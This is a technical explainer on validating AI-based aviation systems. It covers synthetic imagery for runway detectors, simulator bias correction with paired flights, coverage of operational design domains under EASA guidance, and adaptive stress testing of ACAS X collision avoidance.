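Training on synthetic images worked about as well as training on real ones by day and far better by night. The comparison favours the synthetic images in some ways, since there were ten times as many of them and they covered 199 airports instead of 19. The detector had also learned from ordinary photographs before either kind of training. With synthetic training, the night score of 43 is still well below the day score of 58, and we can't tell from the table whether X-Plane draws night badly or detection is harder at night.

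The study shows that synthetic images are useful for training. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined whether developers can also trust them for testing systems that use drone cameras. In one case, four systems looked for debris on roads in 76 real and 200 synthetic images. All four scored lower on the synthetic images, but their ranking stayed the same. In the other case, four detectors looked for vehicles and pedestrians. All four scored higher on the synthetic images, the best detector changed, and three of the six pairwise comparisons reversed. Zhi and colleagues did not calculate margins of error for the second case, so chance may explain some of the reversals. Because the synthetic scores were too low in the first case and too high in the second, no single fixed correction would work for both.

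In *PASS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a landing simulator and argue that plausible images alone don't show that an error model from the simulator will apply to real approaches. A common measure of realism, the Fréchet Inception Distance, runs real and synthetic images through a standard neural network and compares the averages and spreads of its outputs. It is unreliable for small samples, and a good overall score can hide one poorly rendered type of scene. Zhu and colleagues instead check whether, for example, a simulated desert airport resembles real desert airports more than coastal, mountain or urban ones. They don't offer this check as a safety threshold. A detector could still misplace the runway in an image that is clearly of a desert.

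*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) finds no standard benchmark for judging whether synthetic data are representative. The most direct check for a runway detector is to compare its errors on a photograph and on a simulated copy of the same view. If the detector places a runway corner 3 pixels too far right in both, the simulator has reproduced the detector's error for that image.

### How a few flights can correct many simulations

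Whole approaches can be compared in the same way. *FalconWing* (2025) describes ten real landings of a small indoor aircraft with a vision-based controller. The researchers put powder on the landing gear to mark each touchdown, then replayed the landings in a simulator from the same starting states. All ten simulated landings succeeded. Ten pairs could expose a large error in the simulator, but a system that fails one landing in five would still complete ten in a row about 11% of the time.

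With more pairs, a developer can estimate the simulator's bias and subtract it. Suppose a runway detector gives bad guidance in 200 of 10,000 simulated approaches, or 2%. The developer then flies 100 approaches, chosen at random from the same range of conditions, and simulates each one with the recorded path, light and weather:

| | Good in simulation | Bad in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Good in flight | 94 | 1 |
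| Bad in flight | 3 | 2 |

Guidance was bad in 5% of the flights but only 3% of their simulated copies, so the simulator is too optimistic by 2 percentage points:

corrected rate = 2% + (5% − 3%) = 4%

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call the term in brackets the rectifier. It rests on just four disagreements, and its standard error is:

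√[(0.04 − 0.02²) / 100] ≈ 0.02

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 3.9 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 8%. This range is rough because there are so few disagreements, and Badithela and colleagues use a stricter method that holds for small samples. The flights alone give 5%, with a margin of 4.3 points. Ten thousand simulations therefore narrow the margin by less than half a point, and ten million would hardly narrow it further, because nearly all the uncertainty is in the bias.

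Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show what controls the benefit. Their method applies only part of the correction when the simulator is a weak guide, and the variance of the result is:

variance = (1/n) × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)] × (variance of a single flight result)

n is the number of flown pairs, k is the number of extra simulations, and ρ is the correlation between the flown and simulated results. In the example, ρ is about 0.5. The estimate becomes 4.4%, with a margin of 3.7 points, and the 10,000 simulations are equivalent to about 32 extra flights. If ρ were 0.9, they would be equivalent to about 400. Improving the simulator would therefore help a developer in this position much more than running it longer.

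So far, simulators have only modestly reduced the number of real trials needed in practice. Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials in tests with robot arms, and they also give an example in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

Without paired real and simulated runs, even finding the bias is difficult. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) illustrates this with self-driving cars that have 17 near misses in 500 road runs and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated runs. The rates are 3.4% and 2.25%, so the simulator looks optimistic. But the difference of 1.15 points is smaller than its margin of error, about 1.7 points, so it could be due to chance.

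The correction also depends on choosing the flights at random. Test crews tend to fly in good weather, and a bias they measure on clear days may be wrong for hazy ones. Suppose ten of the 100 flights in the example had a low sun, and all four disagreements were among them. The simulator's bias would then be 20 points in low sun and zero otherwise, so the average of 2 points would be wrong for both. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) addresses this by correcting each simulated scenario with pairs from similar scenarios, but this leaves fewer pairs for each correction. With ten low-sun flights, the margin on the 20-point bias would be about 37 points.

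The method cannot establish very low failure rates. If all 100 pairs agree, the developer can be 95% confident only that the simulator misses a real failure in fewer than 3% of approaches. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million paired flights, as many as it would take to test the aircraft directly. Luo and colleagues restrict their method to average performance and leave the rare extremes to other tests.

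### Validating what crews can rarely fly

Developers need simulation most for rare or dangerous conditions, which are also the conditions with the least flight data to check it against. This is a serious problem, and the statistical methods above don't solve it because they need paired simulator and flight data from those same conditions.

Engineers can partly judge how well a simulator models aircraft dynamics beyond the conditions they have tested. The same equations of motion apply in strong and weak gusts, so engineers can check parts of the model separately and track how the error changes as conditions get worse. If a simulator's predicted touchdown is 2 m out in a 10-knot crosswind, 4 m out at 15 knots and 9 m out at 20, they have good reason not to trust it at 30. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the EU's summary of the RoCS project, reports work on tools for judging a simulation's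 credibility when no test data exist to validate it. The project aimed to reduce hazardous flight testing. NASA's standard describes a "model uncertainty factor", which widens or shifts a result to allow for what the model may have missed, but its size is based on past experience rather than data.

The evidence that a simulator matches real flight is weaker for a camera-based network, because a small change in the image can cause a large change in the output. Engineers can check part of the image model on the ground by spraying water on the real lens, photographing a known scene and comparing the network's errors with those on simulated rain. They can also reserve their limited footage of rare conditions for testing. Chigot and colleagues used no real night images in training, and testing on 200 of them was enough to show that a detector's score fell from 58 by day to 43 at night.

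An imperfect simulator can still find faults. If a detector fails in simulated fog, engineers can examine the image to find the cause, then try to reproduce the problem with a real camera. A pass in the same fog is much weaker evidence, because simulated fog may be easier to see through than real fog. A developer with no real fog footage could reasonably use the simulator to search for failures, but would have little basis for estimating a failure rate from it. The cautious choice would be to leave fog out of the operational design domain until crews have recorded enough footage.

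## How is coverage of the operating conditions measured?

Engineers measure completeness by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into small cells and counting how many contain at least one test. Each cell is a combination of conditions, such as a low sun, a wet runway and a distance of 1 to 1.5 km. They measure representativeness by comparing how often each condition occurs in the test data with how often they expect it in service. Both measures are good for finding gaps, but a cell that contains a test can still have a fault that the test missed, and neither measure covers conditions that the ODD leaves out.

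### Turning the ODD into cells

An ODD usually starts as a written description, and engineers have to turn it into parameters with ranges. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, do this with a table based on an international standard for automated driving. For the runway detector, part of it might look like this:

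| Attribute | In the ODD? | Range | Expected distribution | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to runway | Included | 0.5 to 5 km | Uniform | Satellite position |
| Sun above horizon | Included | At least 3° | From past flight times | Time and position |
| Visibility | Included | At least 5 km | From airport records | Weather report |
| Runway surface | Included | Dry or wet | From airport records | Weather report |
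| Image blur | Included | Up to 1 pixel | From test flights | Camera |
| Snow on runway | Excluded | | | Weather report |

The table includes blur because EASA separates the operating conditions of the whole system from the ODD of its AI component, and that ODD may need extra parameters for the sensors. The component's ranges can also be narrower than the system's, if the network performs well in only part of the system's ranges. Some parameters, such as a wet surface, may never be direct inputs to the network. Werner and colleagues still want developers to record them when collecting data, so that it is clear whether the data include wet runways.

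The relationships between parameters are harder to write down than their ranges. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) say in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that some relationships are almost impossible to define in advance, for example when they depend on the weather. EASA expects experts to review the parameters, the ranges and the relationships.

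Suppose engineers divide distance into nine ranges of 500 m, the sun's height into ten ranges, visibility into five and the surface into two, which gives 900 cells. If the ODD requires 8 km of visibility beyond a distance of 4 km, and the lowest visibility range is 5 to 8 km, 40 cells are outside the ODD and 860 remain. Adding twelve ranges for the sun's direction increases the remaining cells to 10,320, and adding ten levels of blur increases them to 103,200. Every new parameter multiplies the work, so developers have a strong incentive to leave parameters out or make the ranges wide.

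### What EASA expects

Four parts of EASA's concept paper deal with coverage:

- Under DM-07-1, the developer reviews the completeness of the data. EASA suggests dividing the ODD into hypercubes, which are boxes with one dimension for each parameter, and counting the data points in each.
- Under DM-07-2, the developer checks that the data follow the right distribution and are independent samples. EASA mentions standard statistical tests for simple parameters such as altitude, but warns that these may be too shallow for images.
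- Under DM-08, the developer confirms that the test set covers the whole ODD with the "necessary" completeness and representativeness.
- Under LM-16, the developer confirms that the performance evaluation covered all pairs of ODD parameters, and that the stability tests covered the whole ODD. IMP-12 repeats the requirement about pairs for the finished component.

EASA does not say how small the boxes should be, how many points each one needs, or what level of coverage is necessary. It expects developers to decide these case by case, with a good deal of expert judgement.

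The requirement about pairs is much weaker than testing every combination. Suppose a detector fails only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the aircraft is flying towards the sun. These four tests include every pair of values:

- low sun, wet runway, flying away from the sun
- low sun, dry runway, flying towards the sun
- high sun, wet runway, flying towards the sun
- high sun, dry runway, flying away from the sun

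All four pass, because none of them combines the three conditions that cause the failure. Pairwise testing is still useful, since it finds any fault that depends on only one or two parameters and needs far fewer tests.

### Counting cells for a collision-avoidance system

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, set a stricter standard, with at least one test in every relevant cell. They tried it on VerticalCAS, the open-source imitation of an early ACAS X prototype. Its inputs make a convenient ODD because there are only five:

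| Parameter | Range | Number of bins | Size of a bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | ±1,500 ft | 100 | 30 ft |
| Own vertical speed | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min |
| Intruder's vertical speed | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 1 s |
| Previous advisory | Nine advisories | 9 | One advisory |

This grid has 55,296,000 cells but only 19,280 pairs of values. Each test covers ten pairs of values, one for each pair of parameters. The altitude difference and the time form 6,000 pairs of values, and each test covers only one of these, so pairwise coverage needs at least 6,000 tests. Covering every cell takes about 9,000 times that minimum.

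Stefani and colleagues then reduced the grid to 192,000 cells. They gave the previous advisory a single bin because it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. They did the same with the intruder's vertical speed because the intruder flew level in all their simulations.

They also removed cells where a collision seemed impossible or unlikely to matter. With a level intruder, the two aircraft can close vertically at no more than 3,200 ft/min, or about 53 ft per second. A near mid-air collision means passing within 100 ft vertically, so the largest altitude difference that matters is:

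limit = 100 ft + 53 ft/s × time left, up to 1,500 ft

With 10 seconds left, the limit is about 630 ft, so a cell with a difference of 1,000 ft is removed. With more than 26 seconds left, the limit removes no cells. The other rule removes cells in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically because the ownship is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. The altitude limit removes about a fifth of the cells, and the other rule removes half of the rest, leaving 76,416.

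The test data came from earlier simulations that were not designed for coverage. The data had 1.97 million rows but reached only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. Of the 76,416 cells in the final grid, it reached 2,001, or 2.62%. The reductions discarded more than two-thirds of the cells that the data had reached. A likely reason is that VerticalCAS steered the aircraft away from the intruder about 30 seconds before closest approach, so much of the data shows aircraft moving apart.

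A plot of altitude difference against time has large empty areas, so the data fall short of pairwise coverage too. The very low figure shows that the number of rows is a poor measure of coverage, because successive rows from one encounter are nearly identical.

The most useful result is the list of 74,415 empty cells. Engineers can turn each one into a new scenario, run it and count again until no empty cells remain.

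For larger ODDs, Stefani and colleagues propose combining related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain or snow, after checking that this hides no dangerous difference. They also suggest smaller bins where a parameter has more effect on safety, though they used equal bins in this study. Where parameters are related only statistically, a developer could remove very unlikely combinations if, and only if, the regulator agrees. The method does not yet handle categories with no natural order, such as runway marking styles.

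### What the smaller grid could hide

Stefani and colleagues say their reductions preserve every safety-relevant combination. That claim is too strong even for their own simulations, and it's clearly untrue if the intruder can climb or descend.

Suppose the aircraft is 300 ft below an intruder and descending at 500 ft/min, while the intruder is descending at 2,000 ft/min. The rule uses only the aircraft's own vertical speed, so it classifies the two as moving apart. But the vertical gap is closing at 1,500 ft/min, and they will be at the same altitude in 12 seconds. To avoid this error, engineers would have to use the relative vertical speed.

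The altitude limit has the same problem. If each aircraft can close at 3,200 ft/min, the limit with 10 seconds left is almost 1,170 ft, so the cell with a 1,000 ft difference should not have been excluded. Stefani and colleagues do say that the formula must use the sum of both speeds when the intruder can manoeuvre.

Some of the removed cells matter even with a level intruder, because the network being tested can change the flight path. Suppose the aircraft is 150 ft below the intruder, descending at 300 ft/min, with 12 seconds left. If it continues, it will pass 210 ft below. Now suppose the network wrongly tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min. The pilot takes five seconds to react, by which time the gap is 175 ft. In the remaining seven seconds the aircraft climbs 175 ft and hits the intruder. This ignores the time it takes to change from a descent to a climb. A test in that cell would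 be one of the most valuable in the programme, but the rule removes the cell because the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

Cells where no collision is possible are also useful for finding false alerts. The two-neuron network from the first section gave a false alert only when the other aircraft was more than 9 km away, so a tester who had removed distant aircraft as irrelevant would have missed it.

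Ignoring the previous advisory is also risky because the best advice for the same aircraft positions may depend on it. If the system has just told the pilot to climb, the best advice may be to keep climbing, while after a "descend" advisory it may be to keep descending. Testing one case doesn't show how the system handles the other. In the compressed version of ACAS Xu that Julian and colleagues built, the previous advisory helps determine which of the 45 networks runs. With a similar design, engineers who ignored the previous advisory could count a cell as covered after testing only one of several networks that might handle it.

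Together, the two abstractions merge 288 cells into one. This was reasonable for a small demonstration, but a developer seeking approval might not need the abstractions. The full grid has fewer than half as many cells as the horizontal ACAS Xu table has grid points, and a computer can check all of those points. Even if every cell needed its own simulated encounter, 100 processors would finish in about 13 days at two seconds of computing per encounter. It would be safer to keep all five parameters here and use abstractions only for ODDs that are too big to test in full.

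### Comparing the data with expected frequencies

In August 2026 the same team published a method for representativeness in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). They start by choosing a target distribution for each parameter, which states how often each value should occur. They prefer to base the target on real operational data. If there are none, they use, in order of preference, a reference simulation, a physical argument, or expert opinion or an industry standard. A parameter with no basis for a target needs more investigation.

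To compare the data with the target, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the share of cases that should fall in bin x, and Q(x) is the share that does. If the two match in every bin, D is zero. Suppose that visibility should be good in 70% of approaches, moderate in 25% and poor in 5%, but the shares in the test set are 90%, 9% and 1%:

D = 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.90) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.09) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) ≈ 0.16

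Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent, below 0.15 as good, below 0.30 as moderate, below 0.50 as poor and anything higher as a failure. The example is therefore moderate. These are the team's own guide values, and EASA sets no limits.

An empty bin would make the formula divide by zero, so the method gives each empty bin a share of one in a million. If the test set had no poor visibility and 10% moderate visibility, D would be 0.59, a failure. With a share of one in a billion, D would be 0.94. The formula is very sensitive to missing conditions, which is useful, but the exact score then depends on the arbitrary share given to empty bins.

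EASA mentions the chi-squared test as another option. It adds up the squared differences between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

A large total means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences. But for the same percentage difference, the total grows in proportion to the amount of data. Suppose half of all encounters should involve a climb, and the data show 50.2%. With 1,000 independent samples, χ² is 0.016, far below the usual limit of 3.84. With 1.97 million, it is about 32, so the data fail the test, although a difference of 0.2 percentage points hardly matters. In the study, even the time to closest approach failed, despite an almost perfect match.

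The test also assumes that the samples are independent, and these rows are not. Stefani and colleagues replaced the test with Cramér's V, which they define as the square root of χ²/n, where n is the number of samples. They consider values below 0.1 excellent and values of 0.4 or more a failure. In the example, V is 0.004 for both sample sizes.

They applied both measures to VerticalCAS and to HCAS, its counterpart for turns. The ODD was slightly different this time, with altitude differences up to 2,800 ft and times up to 40 seconds for VerticalCAS.

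| System and parameter | Target | Bins reached | Divergence D | Reported V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: altitude difference | Normal | 90% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Vertical: own vertical speed | Normal | 64% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Horizontal: distance | Uniform | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Horizontal: bearing | Uniform | 99% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
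| Horizontal: relative heading | Uniform | 95% | 1.16 | 0.56 |
| Horizontal: intruder's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Stefani and colleagues require data in every bin before they consider either score, and only four of the eight parameters meet this requirement. Counting the bins that contain data is not enough. The altitude data reach 90% of the bins, but most of the data lie within 500 ft of the intruder's altitude, while the target distribution is spread over the whole range.

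The problem may be the target rather than the altitude data. The target came from expert judgement, and Stefani and colleagues accept that realistic encounters probably cluster near small altitude differences. If they do, the developer should correct the target, because adding data to match the old one would make the test set worse.

The excellent score for time to closest approach also gives almost no information about how varied the encounters were. The simulator recorded each encounter at a fixed rate as the time counted down, so even a single encounter would give an almost perfectly uniform distribution.

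The reported values of V also seem too low. For the horizontal distance, which has 100 equal bins, the published formula should give a V of about 0.2 for a divergence of 0.02, ten times the reported value. An extra division by the square root of 99 (the number of bins minus one) would explain the difference. A V of 0.2 would be moderate on the team's scale instead of excellent, so developers should not rely on these ratings until someone has checked the calculation.

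The method also examines one parameter at a time. Suppose 10% of approaches should have a low sun, 10% should have a wet runway, and the two are independent. A test set of 1,000 approaches could have 100 of each and no approach with both. Each parameter would match its target exactly, but the set would lack the ten or so approaches that should have both conditions.

### Completeness and representativeness pull apart

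Stefani and colleagues check representativeness first, because collecting data to correct the frequencies changes which cells are full. But then filling the empty cells adds rare conditions, which changes the frequencies again.

One way round this is to fill every cell and then weight the results. Suppose a detector fails in 10% of tests in difficult cells and 0.1% of tests elsewhere, and the difficult cells make up 1% of real approaches. If half the tests come from difficult cells, the raw failure rate is about 5%. The weighted rate is:

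0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

The safety assessment needs the weighted rate, and calculating it requires knowing how often difficult approaches occur. If they make up 3% of approaches instead of 1%, the rate doubles to about 0.4%. Another option is to keep two test sets, one that follows real frequencies and one that fills the cells.

### Other ways to measure coverage

EASA has supported two projects on these questions. *IPC Project ForMuLA* presents its work with Collins Aerospace on formal methods for machine learning, using a network that predicts how much longer a part will last. According to an August paper by Stefani and colleagues, the ForMuLA team compared the durations of different flight phases with normal distributions, mainly using the chi-squared test. The team found that the test could reject data that looked like a good match and was unreliable with few samples. The test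 can therefore cause problems with small data sets as well as very large ones. To check completeness, the team divided flights by mission pattern and operating environment and inspected the result by eye, which works for a small table but would be impractical for 76,416 cells.

The other project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), looked at a much wider range of methods. EASA (2024) published slides in which its team reported finding more than 80 methods for assessing data and selecting about 20 to test. The aviation data included ACAS Xu tables and photographs of damaged aircraft.

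One method was principal component analysis, which compresses many parameters into two or three so that people can see the data on a plot. Complete data is supposed to spread evenly across the plot. ACAS Xu was a good test case because its table is complete by design. Its plot still showed regular patterns and a strong imbalance between manoeuvres, so an uneven plot does not necessarily mean that data is missing.

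A graph-based method was better suited to finding gaps. It searches for the broadest combinations of conditions with too few examples. If a test set has no images of a wet runway in low sun, the method reports that one combination instead of listing every empty cell at every distance and visibility. It works best for a small number of parameters with distinct categories, and its results depend on the minimum number of examples required for each combination.

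A simple count of test images can be enough to reveal poor coverage. The photographs included 522 images of dents but only three of lightning strikes, and three images cannot cover a useful range of light, distance and damage.

In the *MLEAP* final report, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude that none of the tested methods isolates completeness or representativeness, and that all need careful expert analysis. They recommend using the ODD to plan what data to collect, then using the trained network's behaviour to find weaknesses in those data.

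#### Shapes and densities

Engineers can measure the space around the data points instead of counting cells. A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points, like a rubber band around pins on a board. It is easy to understand, but it counts large gaps in the data as covered. It can also include conditions outside the ODD. In the runway example, the data might include an approach at 4 km with 5 km of visibility, one at 5 km with 8 km of visibility, and others with higher visibility. The hull would then include an approach at 4.2 km with 7 km of visibility, which the ODD excludes.

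Another method draws a sphere around each point and adds up the volumes. The result depends heavily on the size of the spheres, and the total can exceed 100% if they overlap. Density estimation avoids hard edges by replacing each point with a smooth hill and summing the hills. Data are sparse where the sum is low. The April paper by Stefani and colleagues cites work by Hirschle and colleagues, who propose density estimation because it works better with many parameters.

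Christensen, Köster and colleagues use similar hills to derive the ODD itself from data. Each recorded condition has a local score that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. The combined score for a new condition is:

score = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

If two recorded conditions each contribute 0.5 to a new condition's score, that score is 0.75. The new condition is inside the ODD if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. This method can capture relationships that no expert wrote down. But if engineers draw the ODD around their data, the data will cover it well, so they would need other evidence that the ODD includes everything the aircraft will meet in service.

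#### Coverage inside the network

The measures so far describe the inputs, but a network may process two images with similar sun and visibility very differently, and two images from distant cells almost identically. Some researchers therefore measure which neurons respond to the test images, or how the images are distributed in the network's internal features, which are the numbers it calculates between receiving the image and giving its answer.

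The MLEAP team tried this on the damage photographs. Adding altered copies of the images hardly changed the pattern of active neurons, which the team took as a sign that the network was not learning from the copies. The measures of internal features were less successful. Some gave sensible results for a network that recognises handwritten digits but no usable result for the harder task of finding damage.

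Stefani and colleagues regard coverage of the ODD and of internal features as complementary. That seems right, but internal coverage is hard to explain to a regulator. A crew can fly an empty ODD cell described as "low sun, wet runway, 1 km", but an inactive neuron may have no such description. The earlier evidence linking neuron coverage to errors is also weak. Retraining would change the features, so the developer would have to measure them again.

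### A visited cell is not a verified cell

In the VerticalCAS study, a cell counts as covered once a single data point falls inside it, whatever the network's output. Even if testers check every output, one correct output does not show that the network is correct throughout the cell.

In the earlier example of the two-neuron alert, an ODD from 0 to 10 km can be divided into five cells of 2 km. Tests at 1, 3.5, 5, 7 and 8.5 km cover every cell, so coverage is 100%, and the network gives the right answer in each test. But it gives a false alert everywhere between 9 and 10 km, which is half of the last cell.

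The test at 7 km does use the faulty weight, but the output is −2 instead of −3, so there is still no alert. Stefani and colleagues cite a model of this situation by the software researcher Jeffrey Voas. A test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault changes something inside the program, and that change reaches the output. Visiting a cell guarantees at most the first of these conditions.

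Cofer (2023) gives an example from a Boeing collision-avoidance network. A formal verification tool confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder that was dangerously close and flying in the same direction. The tool also found that the aircraft failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. If that failure occurs only at the edge of a cell, a random test inside the cell will probably miss it. Testers should therefore include the edges, though a fault can also lie in the middle.

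Running more tests in each cell gives stronger evidence, but the total grows quickly. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 failure-free tests in each cell, or almost 23 million for all 76,416 cells. That is practical for a small network in a simulator but not for a camera in flight. Using smaller cells may be more useful than adding tests to each cell where the correct answer changes quickly, such as near the boundary between "climb" and "descend".

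### Parameters nobody listed

In the table format that Werner and colleagues use, any attribute not listed is assumed to have no effect on the system. They say developers must check this assumption, but coverage measures cannot show whether it holds.

Suppose water droplets on the lens make the runway detector unreliable, but the ODD has no parameter for the state of the lens. If the developer tests all 860 cells with a clean lens, completeness is 100%, and every listed parameter can match its target distribution exactly. If the developer had included two lens conditions, clean and wet, there would be 1,720 cells, and the same tests would give a completeness of only 50%.

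Density and feature measures also can't reveal an operating condition that is absent from the data. They can sometimes separate wet-lens images from clean ones without labels, but only if the data contain both.

Developers can also look for missing parameters as Werner and colleagues do, by starting with descriptions of how crews will use the system, comparing them with existing standards and asking specialists to review the result. They also record which sensor supplies each value. This record could prompt someone to ask what happens when the camera is wet, dirty or badly aligned.

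Test failures can also reveal a missing parameter. Suppose 300 tests fall in the same cell, with nearly the same sun, distance, visibility and surface, and 12 of them fail. Either the cell is too large or something not on the list of parameters is affecting the result. Engineers can compare the 12 failures with the 288 successes. If most of the failures but few of the successes have droplets on the lens, droplets should be added as a parameter. Engineers then have to divide the cells again, recalculate the coverage and run new tests for any halves left empty.

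## How are rare failures found and their probability estimated?

To find rare failures, engineers use a program to search for them in a simulator. To estimate how often those failures would occur in service, they simulate dangerous conditions far more often than the conditions really arise, then correct for this in the calculation. The search alone can't provide this estimate because it picks the worst conditions it can find. It might produce 500 failures in 1,000 runs of a system that would fail once in a million flights.

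Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, add a task between finding any failure and estimating the probability of failure: finding the most likely failure. This is useful because a search that allows absurd conditions can nearly always find some failure. For example, no collision-avoidance system can prevent a collision if the other aircraft swerves into its path one second before they pass.

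### Why random simulation is slow

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw conditions at their real frequencies, run the simulator N times and count the failures. If the true probability is p, the typical error, as a fraction of p, is:

relative error ≈ 1 / √(N × p)

Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to within about 10% takes a billion runs, which produce about 100 failures. At two seconds of computing per run, 100 processors would need nearly eight months. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, they would need 63 years. Thirty million failure-free runs would show that the probability is probably below 10⁻⁷, but would give engineers no failures to examine.

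### Where simulated traffic comes from

Finding rare failures and estimating their probability both require realistic conditions. For collision avoidance, these come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they are close to each other. Katz and colleagues describe models that researchers built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The researchers found the encounters in the tracks, extracted quantities such as speed and vertical rate, and fitted two Bayesian networks, which are sets of linked probability tables that record which quantities depend on which.

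The first network generates the start of an encounter. It might sample an altitude, then a speed that is common at that altitude. If it sampled the two separately, it would produce too many slow aircraft at 35,000 feet. The second network then moves the encounter forward in small time steps. For example, an aircraft that is turning in one step is likely to keep turning in the next.

Correlated models generate both aircraft together. They represent traffic under air traffic control, where one controller's instructions affect both flight paths. Uncorrelated models generate each aircraft separately and suit pilots who fly by sight without a controller. There may be too little data on new types of aircraft, in which case experts have to supply the probabilities.

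An encounter model covers only the traffic in its data. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) compares a radar-based model with models built from ADS-B, the position reports that many aircraft broadcast. The radar model excludes altitudes below 500 feet above the ground because radar positions are too uncertain there. The ADS-B models treat each type of aircraft separately but leave out aircraft that do not broadcast. According to *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (2020), the FAA has used encounter models to develop and certify collision-avoidance systems for crewed aircraft, but many older models do not show how crewed aircraft behave where drones are likely to fly.

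A newer option is a generative model, which learns from recorded flights and produces new ones like them. *FlowATC* (2026) does this for the busy airspace around San Francisco Bay. Where routes divide, it reproduces the proportions of aircraft that went each way, without having been given the charts. This is encouraging for ordinary traffic, but it is weak evidence that the model correctly represents a manoeuvre that one pilot in a million makes.

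Encounter models give a failure probability per encounter, which engineers convert to a rate per flight hour. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. If an aircraft has one encounter every 1,000 hours, as in the earlier example, and one encounter in 10,000 leads to a near mid-air collision, the rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Katz and colleagues report that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions would be an actual collision, so the collision rate would be below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

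### How adaptive stress testing works

Random simulation learns nothing from one run to the next. Adaptive stress testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, and it looks for the most likely way to make the system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X. It has four parts:

1. **The simulator.** Each aircraft has sensors, a copy of ACAS X, a pilot and a simple model of its motion. The pilot obeys the first advisory after five seconds and any later one after three.
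2. **The disturbances.** Every second, the simulator draws the pilots' own changes of speed, turn and climb from an encounter model. While a pilot is obeying an advisory, only the speed and turn are random.
3. **The score.** The search receives the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. If the encounter ends without a near mid-air collision, it also loses points in proportion to the distance by which the aircraft missed.
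4. **The search algorithm.** It chooses disturbances, sees the score, and gradually learns which choices lead to high scores.

The logarithms steer the search towards likely failures. If three manoeuvres have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, their logarithms add up to −9.2. If all three have probabilities of 0.01, the total is −13.8. When both sequences end in a near mid-air collision, the first scores higher because it is 100 times more likely. A sequence in which the aircraft miss each other by 800 feet loses another 800 points, so it ranks below both.

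Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also plays board games such as Go. The tree starts at the beginning of the encounter, and each branch is one possible set of disturbances for the next second. At each point the algorithm picks the branch with the highest value of:

average score so far + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of times the search has reached this point, n is the number of times it has tried this branch, and c sets how strongly it favors branches it has tried less often. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. After 100 visits, a branch that the search has tried 50 times gets a bonus of about 30, while one it has tried twice gets about 152. The search therefore chooses the less-tried branch even if its average score is 120 points lower. The algorithm also adds new branches as visits accumulate, up to about 25 after 100 visits. When it reaches a new point, it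 simulates the rest of the encounter with random disturbances and uses the final score to update the averages along the path.

The prototype was a compiled program, and the researchers could not read or reset its internal state. Instead, they had the search algorithm choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds from the start. Engineers can use the same method on a neural network or on a supplier's software whose internals they cannot access.

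### What the search found in ACAS X

| Test | Starting situations | Near mid-air collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | In 18 situations |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | In 25 situations |
| ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28, from 10 situations |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39, from 22 situations |

In the two-aircraft test, the search ran 2,000 simulations from each starting situation. In a separate comparison, random simulation with the same computing time found no near mid-air collisions.

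The 18% is not a failure rate, because the tests started from situations likely to lead to a near mid-air collision and the search then chose the worst manoeuvres it could. Lee and colleagues also give a probability density for each failure they describe. Because a density is not a probability, it can be used to rank failures from the same test, but it can't be used to estimate how many flights will pass between failures.

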